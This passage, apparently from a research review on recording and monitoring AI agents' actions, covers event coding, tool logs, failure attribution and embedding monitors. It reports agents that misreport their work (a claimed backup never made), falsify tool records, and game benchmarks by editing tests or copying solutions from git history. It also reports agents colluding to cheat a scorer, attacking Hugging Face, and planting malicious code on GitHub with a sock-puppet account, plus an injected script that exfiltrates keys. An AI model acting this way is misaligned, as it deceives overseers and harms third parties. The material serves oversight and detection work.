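Line 8 produces two records because the message contains two claims. (A full table would also include a record for sending the message.) The claim about the backup gets the mode "completed" because the agent reported the backup as completed, and the evidence field shows that only the agent's word supports it.

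Record 5 names the operations agent as the actor, although it was following an instruction. Pei's rules for tracing failures would make the repair agent the main suspect, because an agent that faithfully carries out a bad instruction is not the origin of the fault. A monitor can apply this rule only if the records include the instruction, as they do in record 4.

### Two queries

Suppose that the records are in a database. A monitor could then look for completed changes outside the task:

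```sql
SELECT * FROM events
WHERE action = 'CHANGE'
  AND mode = 'completed'
  AND in_task = 'no'
  AND evidence = 'observed';
```

This returns record 3, the deleted rows. Dropping the condition on event mode would also return the failed restart, and dropping the condition on the action would add the instruction to the operations agent and the email to PayLink. A monitor could use the narrow version for urgent alerts and a broader one for a weekly review.

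The other query looks for claims with no matching act. It takes each completed action that the agent reported and searches for an earlier observed record with the same actor, action and target:

```sql
SELECT * FROM events AS claim
WHERE claim.evidence = 'self-reported'
  AND claim.mode = 'completed'
  AND NOT EXISTS (
    SELECT 1 FROM events AS act
    WHERE act.evidence = 'observed'
      AND act.mode = 'completed'
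      AND act.actor = claim.actor
      AND act.action = claim.action
      AND act.detail = claim.detail
      AND act.target = claim.target
      AND act.line < claim.line);
```

Here `detail` is the part of the action after the colon, such as "delete". The query returns record 9, the backup. It doesn't return record 8, because record 7 shows that the agent ran the test.

Record 7 doesn't show whether the test passed, however. A failed test is still a completed run, so the query would accept a false report of success. To rule that out, a person would have to look at line 7, or the format would need a field for the result. The software by Khan and K S has the same weakness, since it detects that a check took place but not whether it succeeded.

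The query also depends on consistent names. If the agent had saved a real backup as `orders.sql` and the coder had recorded the file name as the target, the claim would appear to have no matching act. A match can also be missing because the log is incomplete, so the results are cases for a person to check, not proof that the agent lied.

### Claims and acts in real sessions

Khan and K S did a related analysis of their 45 sessions, which ran from April to October 2026. The agent was GitHub Copilot, which keeps a to-do list and ticks off its own items. It marked an item as completed after editing files in 322 cases, and in 186 of these (57.8%) it had not checked its work between the edit and the tick. Khan and K S counted almost anything as a check, including running the changed program or opening the page in a browser.

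They also looked at 893 stretches of work in which the agent edited code, each running from one human message to the next. They estimate that 23.4% ended without any check after the last edit (95% confidence interval 17.1% to 35.7%).

These figures don't measure false claims. The agent had made the edits, many of which may have been correct, and "completed" doesn't necessarily mean "tested". The engineer may also have tested some of the work by hand, which would not appear in the logs. An agent that reports a backup it never made is a more serious problem, and the study doesn't estimate how common that is.

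The study also shows how much a result can depend on the coding rules. Under the first version of the rules, 42.1% of the stretches appeared to end without a check, compared with 25.1% under the fourth. The early rules matched commands that resembled tests, but formal tests were only 4.5% of the agent's checks. The agent more often ran the changed program, opened a page or tried to load the new code. One of the researchers examined 30 of the cases labelled as unchecked under the final rules and found that 25 were in fact unchecked, so the corrected estimate is lower than 25.1%. A query for unsupported claims has the same problem, because every kind of act that the coder fails to recognise makes some true claims look false.

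### What a parser can read

A parser, a program that extracts fields according to fixed rules, works well when the log already labels the information. A language model can interpret unlabeled text, but some information is in neither the labels nor the text.

| Field | Parser | Language model | Information from elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | agent and session identifiers | – | who uses a shared account |
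| On behalf of | assignment number, if logged | a guess from the content | assignment number, if not logged |
| Action | tools with one purpose, such as "edit file" | shell commands, scripts, messages | a script whose text is not in the log |
| Target | file path or email address in its own field | a path or table name inside a command | which database `$DB_URL` refers to, and who owns it |
| Event mode | success and error codes | plans, promises and unclear output | whether a silent command worked |
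| In task | a recorded approval or rejection | comparison of the action with the instruction | permission given in conversation |
| Evidence | line number | which sentence contains a claim | – |

Gao and Chen had to write four separate parsers because their 557 sessions came in four incompatible formats. One family of agents edited files through shell commands, with the file's path only in the text of the command. A parser that read only the labelled fields would have found no documentation events for those agents, and a researcher might have concluded that they never worked on documentation. The format of the tools' output also varied, and Gao and Chen recovered another 4,358 events from nine sessions once the parsers could handle the variants. They compared the number of extracted tool calls with the data set's own count in six sessions, and five matched exactly.

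Rules worked less well for classifying what the parsers found. Gao and Chen's first rules, based on file names and paths, put 54% of the documentation events in a leftover category. A language model then labelled 500 of the 527 paths and classified many of the files as agents' working notes, a category missing from the original scheme. No person has checked these labels against a reference set, so we don't know how accurate they are.

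Shell commands are the hardest part of the action field to code. A program could recognise `DELETE FROM orders` in line 3 of the invented transcript, because database commands have a fixed grammar, but `python cleanup.py` gives almost no information about what it does. If the agent wrote that script earlier in the session, a language model could work out what the command does from the script's text. If the script was already on the computer, its text may not be in the transcript, in which case the model should record the action as unknown instead of guessing from the name.

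A command also may not show whose resource it touches. `$DB_URL` stands for an address stored elsewhere, which could point to a developer's practice database or the shop's live one. Mara's company would have to supply a list of its databases and their owners. Without one, a language model might make the plausible but possibly wrong assumption that a deletion during a test repair took place in a test database.

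A language model is most useful for deciding what the task authorised, which people are also likely to disagree about. Mara's instruction rules out changes outside the repository, so the deletion is easy to code as unauthorised. A backup would also be a change outside the repository, but few developers would object to it. The edit to the test file looks authorised, but if the agent had removed the test's only check, the test would pass and nothing would be repaired. Record 2 would be identical in both cases, so the coder needs to read the edit.

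Gao and Chen chose not to code why an agent read a document, because tool calls don't contain the purpose and nobody could prove an inferred one wrong. Whether an action was within the task is easier to code, because the instruction and the act should both be in the transcript. A codebook could settle many borderline cases with examples, as CAMEO's does. Gao and colleagues keep a similar library for Act-ONOMY. It contains ambiguous passages, the labels people gave them and the rules behind those decisions, and the language model uses it when a label is uncertain. But nobody seems to have measured how often two people agree on what a task authorised.

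It makes sense to run the parser first and use a language model only for the remaining fields. The model then cannot miscopy a file path that the log records exactly. Each field should also have a label showing whether the parser or the model filled it in, so a company that changes its model knows which fields to recode.

### What existing logs record

Companies already log agents' actions on a large scale. Elastic's *13 million tool calls* describes how the software company Elastic began recording the work of Cursor, a coding agent, on its employees' computers in May 2026. Elastic configured Cursor to run a 280-line script at set points, such as before a shell command or after an edit, and the script writes one log entry each time. In two months, Elastic collected more than 13 million events from over 1,100 machines and nearly 900 users.

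The entries are simple enough that Elastic's staff can search for every agent that read a file of passwords or keys, or every command that downloaded a program and immediately ran it. They found that agents read files about four times as often as they run shell commands. They also found more than 300 different outside tool servers in use, 86% of which were used by only one or two people.

The searches for commands and files work like dictionary patterns and have similar problems. A search for "credentials" also found ordinary project files with that word in their names, so Elastic made the pattern stricter. The search for downloaded programs only matches a single command that both downloads and runs a program, so it would miss an agent that did these in separate commands.

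Elastic's first script stored each event as Cursor supplied it, so the location of a shell command depended on the type of event. This made searching awkward, so Elastic rewrote the script to copy the tool, command, file path and server into fixed fields. The new version also keeps the original data, so new details from Cursor are available before they have a field. An event coder should likewise keep the original data alongside the fixed fields, because nobody can predict every question that will come up in monitoring.

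The other two formats in the table below are proposals for common standards. Pei's draft is meant for finding why an agent failed and has no reported implementation that works across systems. OpenTelemetry is an open-source project that defines common names for monitoring data. Its *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* includes a record for each tool call. The project still labels its AI conventions as in development, and Wang (2026) reports in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions* that they had no official release as of 21 August.

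| Field | Elastic | Pei | OpenTelemetry tool record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actor | user account, computer, agent and session | required | missing; a linked record may supply it |
| On behalf of | user account only | optional, for work passed between actors | missing |
| Action | tool name and full command | general type required, exact action optional | tool name recommended |
| Target | file path or server, if the tool has one | missing | only within the tool's arguments, which are optional |
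| Event mode | separate entries before and after a call | started, ok, error, cancelled or unknown | error type if the call failed |
| In task | missing | separate record of whether a rule was broken | missing |
| Evidence | original data from Cursor | references marked observed, self-reported or derived | arguments and results, both optional |

None of the three has a field that records whether the task authorised an action. Pei's separate record, whose result can be "pass", "approaching", "violation" or "unknown", comes closest. It could show whether the action was authorised if an operator turned Mara's instruction into a rule, but the draft leaves each operator to write the rules.

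The logs also omit some material a coder would need to fill the gaps. If Mara had used Cursor at Elastic, the company's log would contain the command that deleted the orders but not her instruction or the agent's final message, because Elastic excludes prompts, model responses and file contents to protect employees' privacy. A monitor could find the deletion but could not tell from the log whether Mara had asked for it, and would not see the false claim about the backup. OpenTelemetry also leaves out instructions, inputs and outputs unless the operator chooses to store them.

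Microsoft's *Audit Agent Actions* describes a fuller log, for an agent that handles faults in the company's Azure cloud service. It records each tool's input and output, the agent's replies to the user, transfers of work between agents, and people's decisions to approve or reject an action. A coder could compare the replies with the tool results to look for unsupported claims. An approval is better evidence of authorisation than a model's reading of the original instruction, though it covers only the actions the agent asked permission for.

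*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026), an IETF draft from August, would require every record to include the agent's identity, a category for the action and its outcome. In *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions*, a draft from September, Kuehlewind and Birkholz (2026) argue that existing audit logs don't consistently show who delegated what, what the user intended or how authorisation changed.

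An operator can start coding events before a standard exists by storing the instruction and final message under restricted access, numbering every assignment, and keeping a list of its systems and their owners. The stored texts and assignment numbers would be hard or impossible to reconstruct after an incident, but a coder can add action categories and task judgements to old transcripts at any time.

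## Can a log establish which agent acted, and what it did?

Software writes an entry in a tool log whenever an agent uses a tool, so an act can enter the log without a reporter hearing about it or an editor finding it interesting. Tool logs therefore avoid much of the bias in news data, but they can still have gaps, wrong names or false entries. Investigators ran into all three problems after an incident at OpenAI in July 2026.

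OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and meant each agent to work alone. About 1,200 of them found they could leave messages for one another in a shared software repository. Many had exercises that, by mistake, could not be solved in the intended way, and they used the messages to look for ways to cheat the automated scorer. About 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data sets, mostly to try to learn how the scorer worked.

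In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) tried to reconstruct what the agents had done. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. In six days at OpenAI, they studied over 70,000 messages and files from the board and about 1,300 transcripts, many of which were millions of words long.

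### Tracing messages to their authors

The agents often put names in their messages, but any agent could post under any name, so a name doesn't establish who wrote a message. One reply starts with `zzR_JANFE78_TO_FEBFE78B`, which an investigator could easily turn into an event record with JANFE78 as the actor and FEBFE78B as the target. To establish who wrote the reply, the investigator has to find the agent transcript containing the tool call that posted it.

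Wijk and colleagues tested how often messages could be traced to the actions that wrote them. They randomly sampled 100 messages from 7–13 July, leaving out files, and had an AI agent search every transcript for the matching actions.

| Result of the search | Messages |
|---|---|
| Found the agent and the exact action | 93 |
| Found the agent but not the action | 6 |
| Found neither | 1 |

In most of the six cases, the part of the transcript that would have shown the action was missing. Wijk and colleagues conclude that their transcripts cover the agents behind well over 95% of the activity on the board, and a bit over 90% of the activity itself. (Their more detailed table adds up to 101, probably because one message fits two descriptions.) With a sample of 100, the 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 97% for finding the exact action and about 95% to almost 100% for finding the agent.

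These figures are much higher than most of the scores for coding news, but the task was easier. A message on the board is a long, unusual string, so an investigator who finds the same string in a tool call can be fairly sure of the match. A command that deletes a folder called `backups` is less distinctive, and several agents might have run it. The test also measures how often the search produced a match, and nobody seems to have checked all 93 matches independently.

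An earlier test had a very different result. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues could trace only three of 15 messages about the Hugging Face attack to agents in that set. OpenAI searched more thoroughly and traced six of the same 15. It then repeated the test with around 300 messages, traced 25% of them, and estimated that the set contained roughly 30% of the relevant activity. The later, larger set came from a simpler search, for any transcript that contained the board's address.

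The message board gave the investigators a list of events that didn't depend on which transcripts OpenAI had selected. Without it, they might not have known how much was missing. Researchers who work with news rarely have such a list. An operator could test its own logs the same way, by taking a random sample of changes from a database or a mail server and looking for the agent action behind each one.

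### Handles and accounts

Finding the author of a message is useful only if the investigator knows which names belong to which agents. Wijk and colleagues first thought that "PHASEONE" in the messages meant a phase of some project. On their third visit to OpenAI, they learned that it was an agent's name. Two agents used it. PHASEONE10841 set up the board, and a later agent with the same exercise and a similar name took over its work and gave assignments to hundreds of others. An event coder that treated "PHASEONE" as one actor would have attributed the second agent's assignments to the first.

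One agent admitted that it had accidentally posted as another agent and set off an action nobody wanted. Some agents then began to sign their messages cryptographically, and 19 agents had published keys and signed 429 messages by the end of 13 July. A valid signature shows that a message came from whoever holds the key, but not who that is, and any agent could have published a key under any name. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

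It was also hard to tell whom an agent was acting for. An agent called 38148c found working Hugging Face passwords or keys and reasoned that it needed to "report to MARB". Wijk and colleagues infer that an agent called MARB051 had probably given it the job, but they aren't sure. Assignments also passed through several agents. In a random sample of 30 agents, nine had received work that traced back to PHASEONE10841's successor.

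Later the same month, the AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different problem with names while testing the hacking skills of several models. The models had open internet access, and the developers' safety filters for hacking were switched off. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent based on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to add malicious code to a public software project on GitHub, a site where developers share and review code. According to an AISI statement quoted in a blog post by Simon Willison, the agent also created a second account, posing as another person, to endorse its own proposal. The project's maintainer refused the code.

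The agent also left public instructions for reusing its accounts, and later agents found and used them. One agent therefore had several accounts, and more than one agent could be behind the same account:

| Event | Actor according to GitHub | Actual actor |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal of the malicious code | account A | first agent |
| Endorsement of the proposal | account B | first agent |
| Later use of an account the first agent left behind | the first agent's old account | another agent |

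A coder with only GitHub's public records would see a proposal from one account and apparently independent support from another. With the institute's transcripts, the coder can connect both accounts to one run. A fixed list of accounts and their owners would still fail because the owners changed, so the record needs separate fields for the account, the run and the time. News coders had a similar problem with Boutros Boutros-Ghali, whose code had to change when his job did.

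A single transcript can contain text from more than one model. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, reports that the logged reasoning of Mythos 5 was a summary written by a smaller model. At one point the smaller model appeared to refuse to continue, writing that it would not help with plans for social engineering or breaking into accounts, before the summary resumed. An event coder could easily record, mistakenly, that the agent refused to carry out the attack, when the refusal apparently came from the summariser.

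Better labels at the source would prevent some of these mistakes. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes to build a trace of each agent's identity into the text it generates, so that an auditor could tell which agent wrote which part even if the log doesn't record it. This might help with a report that several agents wrote together, but it wouldn't show which agent deleted a file, because a deleted file carries no such trace.

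### Missing stretches and missing times

Most of the OpenAI transcripts lacked a small part of the agent's activity. One cause was resets of the isolated environments in which the agents worked. A reset erased the most recent part of the transcript and of the agent's own memory, but the agent's messages stayed on the board. One agent in the tracing test noticed messages it had written but could not remember sending. Wijk and colleagues estimate that resets erased the record of 3–4% of what the agents did after finding the board. Other transcripts seem to have ended early, since messages from the same agents appeared on the board up to several hours later.

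Gaps like these matter most when a monitor looks for something that didn't happen, such as a backup that an agent falsely claims to have made. Numbering the entries in order, without restarting after a reset, would help the monitor tell a false claim from a lost entry. For example, a jump from 411 to 438 would show that 26 entries are missing.

The transcripts also had no times for individual actions, only an approximate start and end. Wijk and colleagues estimated the others from moments when an agent happened to see the time, for example after running the command `date`. They spaced the entries between two such moments evenly. If an agent saw 14:00 and, 40 entries later, 14:20, the tenth entry would get the time 14:05. The estimate would be wrong if one of the 40 entries was a command that ran for 15 minutes.

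To check the method, they hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbours. The median error was about 12 seconds, 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes, and the worst was about nine hours off. This test makes the method look more accurate than it is, because known times tend to occur close together and the method is least reliable where they are far apart. OpenAI also looked up the true times of 20 actions, and the estimates were within a few minutes of them.

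A timestamp error of a few minutes can make it impossible to say which of two agents acted first, though it hardly affects a chart of activity by the hour. The agents' messages can sometimes settle the order, since an agent cannot read a message before another agent has posted it. Otherwise, an investigator may be unable to tell whether an agent started an attack on instruction or had already begun when the instruction came.

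### Errors by the analysis models

Wijk and colleagues could read only a small part of the material themselves, so they relied on agents based on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. They used about $400,000 worth of computing and received well over a thousand pages of analysis. One of these agents left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these errors, but no team could have read everything in six days.

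The investigators also found that GPT-5.6 Sol often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. In one case, an agent used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face project and labelled it as network diagnostics. GPT-5.6 Sol's write-up did not make clear that this was malicious and deceptive. When the investigators had another analysis agent review the case, it argued that the first write-up might even have overstated the problem, partly because the other agents on the message board had approved the plan.

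An event coder could make both of these mistakes. It might copy the agent's own description and record the action as a diagnostic test, or accept other agents' approval as permission and record the action as part of the task. A codebook can prevent the second mistake by stating who may authorise what. To avoid the first, the coder should base its description on the submitted code and use the agent's label only as evidence of what the agent claimed.

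Using GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts was a further weakness, because about 5% of the agents in the incident were instances of the same model. Wijk and colleagues noticed no case of the model misleading them on purpose, but they could not rule it out. A model from another developer would have been a useful second reader, if OpenAI had been willing to share the transcripts with it.

Fine categories were hard to apply to the transcripts, as they are to news. One of the analysis agents listed 56 kinds of work for classifying the messages. The model that applied the list could not reliably tell attempts to alter transcripts from attempts to trick the scorer directly, so Wijk and colleagues merged the two groups. CAMEO's designers had merged promises and agreements for much the same reason.

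One way to check such a review is to see whether it finds incidents that are already known. Anthropic had found four incidents in which a faulty set-up gave Claude access to the open internet during hacking tests. It then searched its logs for signs of internet access and had Claude read the 9.2 million transcripts that the search flagged. The review found the four incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but four incidents are too few to show that the review misses little. Even if they were a random sample, the result would be compatible with a review that finds only 40% of such incidents.

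### Recording outside the agent's process

Agents had falsified tool records in at least 96 of the OpenAI transcripts, or about 7%, although all the cases that Wijk and colleagues found were small tests and easy to spot. An investigator who suspects falsification needs a second record that doesn't depend on the agent.

*AgentSpy* (Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues, 2026) argues that even an accurate transcript leaves out too much, because its smallest unit is a single action. If the agent runs a script, the transcript contains the command but not which files the script opens or which computers it contacts. The paper's software, also called AgentSpy, runs the agent in a virtual machine and records its network traffic, along with the system calls made by the agent and every program it starts. A system call is a program's request to the operating system, for instance to open a file, start another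 program or connect to another computer.

Bühler and colleagues give the example of an agent that checks the references in a bibliography. An attacker has added a line to the agent's guidance that tells it to run a script called `sync_cache.sh`. The script uploads the user's private login keys to an outside address and then does the checks that the user expects. A coder would get different event records from the two logs:

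| Log | Action | Target |
|---|---|---|
| Transcript | RUN: program | `sync_cache.sh` |
| System calls | READ: file | private key |
| System calls | SEND: data | `drop.example.net` |

The last row involves a small inference, because the system calls show that the program opened the key and then connected to the address, but not what it sent. Still, this kind of log would show much of what a command such as `python cleanup.py` does. If the script deleted rows from a database on another computer, the system calls would show a connection to the database, but only the database's own log would show the deletion.

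Bühler and colleagues tested AgentSpy on five tasks, each with a different kind of attack. They ran each task five times with the malicious instruction and five times without it. The agent carried out the attack in 18 of the 25 runs with the instruction. AgentSpy's fixed rules, which flag actions such as opening a private key or contacting an unlisted address, caught 14 of these and raised no false alarms, so precision was 100% and recall 78%. All four misses were the same backdoor, which changed a setting in a folder where the agent was free to write and would have done harm only if the agent had later uploaded code. Because the test included only one example of each kind of attack, the 78% depends heavily on which examples the researchers chose.

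Bühler and colleagues also used AgentSpy to examine successful runs, covering 88 combinations of task and model in which the agent had passed every test three times. In 16 of them (18%), at least one run included activity unrelated to the task, such as unrequested web access. In six, all with the same model, the agent had read the files containing the tests. Two of the researchers judged each case separately and disagreed on only two cases. When the system calls left an agent's intent unclear, they checked the transcript.

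The two logs complement each other. System calls show which program opened a file, but they don't include the instruction, the reason or what the agent claimed to the user. A coder needs to connect each system call to the tool call that caused it. AgentSight, a related system that Bühler and colleagues describe, does this by matching each action to the model's message that led to it.

An outside recorder also has to be out of the agent's reach. AgentSpy's recorder runs in the same virtual machine as the agent, and the software copies the records out only after the run. Bühler and colleagues assume that the operating system is trustworthy, but an agent that gained administrator rights could presumably stop the recorder or change its files. Immediately sending each entry to another machine would at least protect the entries made before the agent gained those rights. Recording seems to slow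 agents little, since AgentSpy had no measurable effect on their speed, though the test was too small to detect anything but a large effect.

### Which agent caused the failure?

A complete and accurate log can show who performed every action without showing which agent was responsible for a failure. Suppose a planning agent picks the wrong database in step 2, a coding agent queries it in step 5, and a testing agent reports an error in step 9. The event record for step 5 correctly lists the coding agent as the actor, but that agent was only following the planning agent's choice of database.

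Researchers have turned this into a task with a definite answer. In the definition that *ReCast* (2026) uses, a step is decisive if the run would have succeeded had the agent acted correctly at that step, with everything before it unchanged. Several steps can meet this condition, so the answer is the earliest one:

t* = min { t : correcting step t would make the run succeed }

In the example, t* is 2 and the responsible agent is the planner.

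*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for identifying the agent and step responsible for a failure, with logs of failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recounts that the best results were 53.5% for naming the agent and 14.2% for naming the step, and that some methods did worse than guessing.

Guessing is not hopeless when there are few agents to choose from. In the 121 Who&When cases that *POIROT* (2026) uses, 23 have two agents, 89 have three and nine have four. A random guess would name the right agent in

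(23 × 1/2 + 89 × 1/3 + 9 × 1/4) ÷ 121 ≈ 36%

of these cases. The comparison with 53.5% is rough, because that figure may cover a different mix of cases, but the best method of 2025 was clearly not far above chance. Naming the step is harder because there are many more steps than agents, and *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a method can choose the wrong step and still get the agent right.

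These scores are too old to describe current systems. Who&When Pro, a larger successor, also includes runs with a single agent, where a method only has to identify the step that went wrong. *CoEvo-RSI* (October 2026) excludes those runs because methods already get nearly all of them right, and tests on the 1,750 text-only runs with several agents. This suggests that runs with several agents are still hard enough to separate good methods from bad ones.

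The logs and the answer key also caused some of the low scores in 2025. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026) introduced TraceElephant, a benchmark whose logs include what each agent received as well as what it produced. Logs that contain only outputs can leave the cause of a failure ambiguous, because a bad answer may come from a bad instruction. Including the inputs removes most of this ambiguity. In the example above, an investigator would need to see that the planner had told the coding agent which database to use.

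MP-Bench, from *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), allows more than one defensible answer about which agent caused a failure. For example, if a planner chose the wrong database but the coding agent could perhaps have noticed, experts may reasonably disagree about which mattered more. The paper attributes much of the models' apparent weakness at failure attribution to benchmarks that accept a single answer, and finds that current models can give explanations much like those of experts. A monitor should therefore not expect every failure to have one culprit.

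Scores from different benchmarks also need care because the scoring rules can differ. In one part of Who&When Pro, the reference answers give only an agent and a round of discussion, so *BLADE* (2026) counts any turn by that agent in that round as the right step. Elsewhere, the method must name the exact step. *BLADE* also removes background data that would reveal where the benchmark's makers had planted an error. If a test left that data in, a method could score well by using it instead of working out where the error was.

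It makes sense for event records to keep the actor separate from any finding of responsibility. The actor field can come from the log and seldom needs to change. A finding should name the person or model that made it and cite the instruction, action and result it rests on, so that someone else can dispute it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends leaving serious cases to a person.

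## How does embedding monitoring work, and does it register who did what to whom?

An embedding monitor turns each action or transcript into a list of numbers and compares how close those lists are to each other. It doesn't need a set of categories, so it can help people find kinds of misbehaviour that nobody thought to define. It is much less reliable at telling the actor from the target, because swapping the two leaves nearly all the words unchanged.

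### Measuring similarity

The numbers come from an embedding model, which developers usually train on pairs of related texts so that texts with similar meanings get similar embeddings. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the arithmetic is the same with three. These embeddings are invented:

| Text | Embedding | Cosine similarity to the first text |
|---|---|---|
| The agent deleted the backups | (4, 3, 0) | 1.00 |
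| The agent removed the backup folder | (3, 4, 0) | 0.96 |
| The agent checked the weather | (0, 3, 4) | 0.36 |

To find the cosine similarity of two embeddings, multiply them number by number, add up the products and divide by the two lengths:

cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + a₃b₃) ÷ (length of a × length of b)

The length is the square root of the sum of the squares, which is 5 for all three. For the first two texts, the similarity is (4 × 3 + 3 × 4 + 0 × 0) ÷ (5 × 5) = 24 ÷ 25 = 0.96.

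A single similarity score cannot show what differs between two texts. A score of 0.96 could mean that one text uses a synonym, names a different folder or reverses the parties' roles.

Monitors mainly use similarity to search for actions that resemble known bad ones, flag transcripts that are far from normal ones, or compare groups of agents to find what one group does more than the others.

### Searching for known cases

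Suppose a company has found one agent that deleted data without permission and wants to find others. It could embed a description of the incident and retrieve the transcripts with the most similar embeddings.

Rashid and Kellis (2026), in *Retrieved but not ranked*, tested this kind of search on 336 transcripts from a simulated household, where agents follow one of six procedures, such as heating an item and putting it somewhere. They ran 118 searches, each starting from a task instruction, and checked whether the top result followed the same procedure. They then counted a result as correct only if it also involved a different object, or a different object and a different receptacle.

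| What counts as correct | Chance | Qwen | Gemini | MiniLM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same procedure | 16.9% | 75.4% | 74.6% | 50.0% |
| Same procedure, different object | 15.3% | 17.8% | 15.3% | 9.3% |
| Same procedure, different object and receptacle | 14.1% | 11.0% | 8.5% | 6.8% |

Although the scores in the last row are below chance, the embeddings did find similar procedures. They strongly favoured those with the same nouns, and transcripts with the same object stayed in the collection and counted as wrong answers. By subtraction, the first result in 57.6% of the Qwen searches had the right procedure and the same object.

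A company that searched for records similar to a deletion in the `orders` table would probably find other deletions in `orders` ranked above deletions in `invoices`. It could reduce this problem by having a language model choose among the top ten results. In Rashid and Kellis's test, this achieved 43–76% of the improvement possible without searching again.

### Looking for unusual transcripts

A monitor can also learn what normal transcripts look like and flag those that are far from them. One simple method averages the embeddings of all the steps into one embedding for the whole transcript, but one bad step hardly changes the average. If nine normal steps have the embedding (1, 0) and a bad tenth step has (0, 1), the average is (0.9, 0.1), and its similarity to a completely normal transcript is still 0.994. With 99 normal steps and one bad one, the similarity is 0.99995.

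In *Trajectory Guard*, Advani (2026) found that this method worked poorly. GPT-5 inserted one to three unsuitable steps into good plans, for instance a search for new apps in the middle of a customer's phone-contract changes. The test set contained 836 of these altered plans and 1,000 good ones.

| Method | F1 |
|---|---|
| Isolation forest on averaged embeddings | 0.53 |
| One-class SVM on averaged embeddings | 0.55 |
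| Variational autoencoder on averaged embeddings | 0.69 |
| Similarity between task and plan, after extra training | about 0.82 |
| Trajectory Guard | 0.92 |
| Gemini Flash 1.5, a language model that reads the plan | 0.95 |

The first three are standard methods for finding outliers. Two of them had a lower F1 than a monitor that flagged every plan, which would score about 0.63. Their precision, 0.43 and 0.45, was also no better than that of random flagging.

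Trajectory Guard reads the steps in order. It learns to reconstruct normal sequences, so a large reconstruction error suggests an odd step. It also learns whether a plan fits its task. It takes about 32 milliseconds per plan, while the language models Advani tested took at least 557, so it could run before the agent carries out each plan.

It may do less well on real transcripts. Its F1 fell from 0.96 on plans with two to five steps to 0.87 on plans with more than ten, and real agents often take hundreds of steps. It detected 86% of 3,802 cases from a security benchmark and 92% of 184 failure logs from Who&When, but those sets had no normal transcripts, so the results don't measure false alarms. An unsuitable step is also easier to detect when it is unrelated to the task, but in the invented transcript of Mara's test repair, the harmful step was a database command that could easily have been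 part of the job.

### Comparing groups of agents

Hodoscope, an open-source tool from April 2026, compares groups, such as several models on the same tasks or one model on different tasks. *Hodoscope* (Zhong, Saxena and Raghunathan, 2026) argues that misbehaviour is rarely equally common in every group, so a reviewer should start with whatever one group does unusually often. The reviewer then decides whether that behaviour is a problem.

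It works in five steps:

1. A language model summarises each tool call and its result in two short lines, one for what the agent did and one for the apparent reason. For a command that prints lines 360–380 of a particular file, the summary might be "Read a range of lines from a source file" and "For inspecting surrounding logic".
2. An embedding model turns each summary into 3,072 numbers.
3. A method called t-SNE places the summaries on a flat map, keeping close neighbours together as far as possible.
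4. For each group, the tool estimates how densely its actions cover each part of the map. It does this by placing a small smooth hump on every action and averaging the humps, which makes large and small groups comparable.
5. It subtracts the average density of the other groups and colours the map by the result.

The formula for the last step, with *K* groups, is

Δ_g(p) = f_g(p) − [1 ÷ (K − 1)] × Σ f_h(p), summed over every group h other than g

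where f_g(p) is the density of group *g* at point *p*. If three models have densities of 0.08, 0.01 and 0.03 at some point, the difference for the first model is 0.08 − (0.01 + 0.03) ÷ 2 = 0.06. The map would show that point in red, because the first model does this kind of thing more than the others.

A reviewer can click on any point to read the original tool call. To produce a fixed reading order, the tool scores each action by multiplying a weight based on Δ by the distance to the nearest action already on the list. The reviewer then sees the most distinctive behaviour early without reading many similar examples of it.

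### What Hodoscope found

Commit0 is a benchmark in which an agent has to rewrite code that the organisers have removed from a software project. Zhong and colleagues compared 15 models on it and found a cluster of actions that was unusually dense for MiniMax-M2.5. In these actions, the agent searched the project's history with commands such as `git log`, found the removed code and copied it back. Nobody had reported this flaw in the benchmark before. After the organisers removed the old code from the history, MiniMax-M2.5's score fell from 50.0% to 18.8%, and four other models each lost about 12.5 percentage points.

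The published scores are all multiples of one-sixteenth, so the benchmark probably had 16 tasks. If so, MiniMax-M2.5 went from solving eight tasks to solving three, and each of the other models solved two fewer. For any one model, a loss of two tasks could easily be chance. The evidence against MiniMax-M2.5 is stronger because its average running time also rose, from 376 to 1,404 seconds, as expected if it had been taking a shortcut.

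Zhong and colleagues also tested the tool on two problems that others had already found. In one, GPT-5 sometimes changed the tests when given coding tasks that were impossible to solve honestly. In the other, a coding model called iQuest used `git log` to find the official solutions to tasks in SWE-bench, a benchmark of real software faults. The researchers then measured how many actions a reviewer would have to read before reaching a clear case.

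| Comparison | Share of actions that were clear cases | Actions read with Hodoscope | Actions read in random order |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-M2.5 and 14 other models on Commit0 | 17.3% | 1 | 6 |
| GPT-5 on impossible and ordinary tasks | 1.1% | 4 | 91 |
| iQuest and four other models on SWE-bench | 3.3% | 3 | 29 |

This is the source of the paper's claim that the tool reduces review effort by 6 to 23 times. On Commit0 the tool saved the reviewer only five actions, because about one action in six was a clear case. The saving on the impossible tasks is more useful, since a reviewer reading in random order might well give up before the ninety-first action. The measure stops at the first clear case, so it doesn't show how many kinds of misbehaviour the reviewer would miss.

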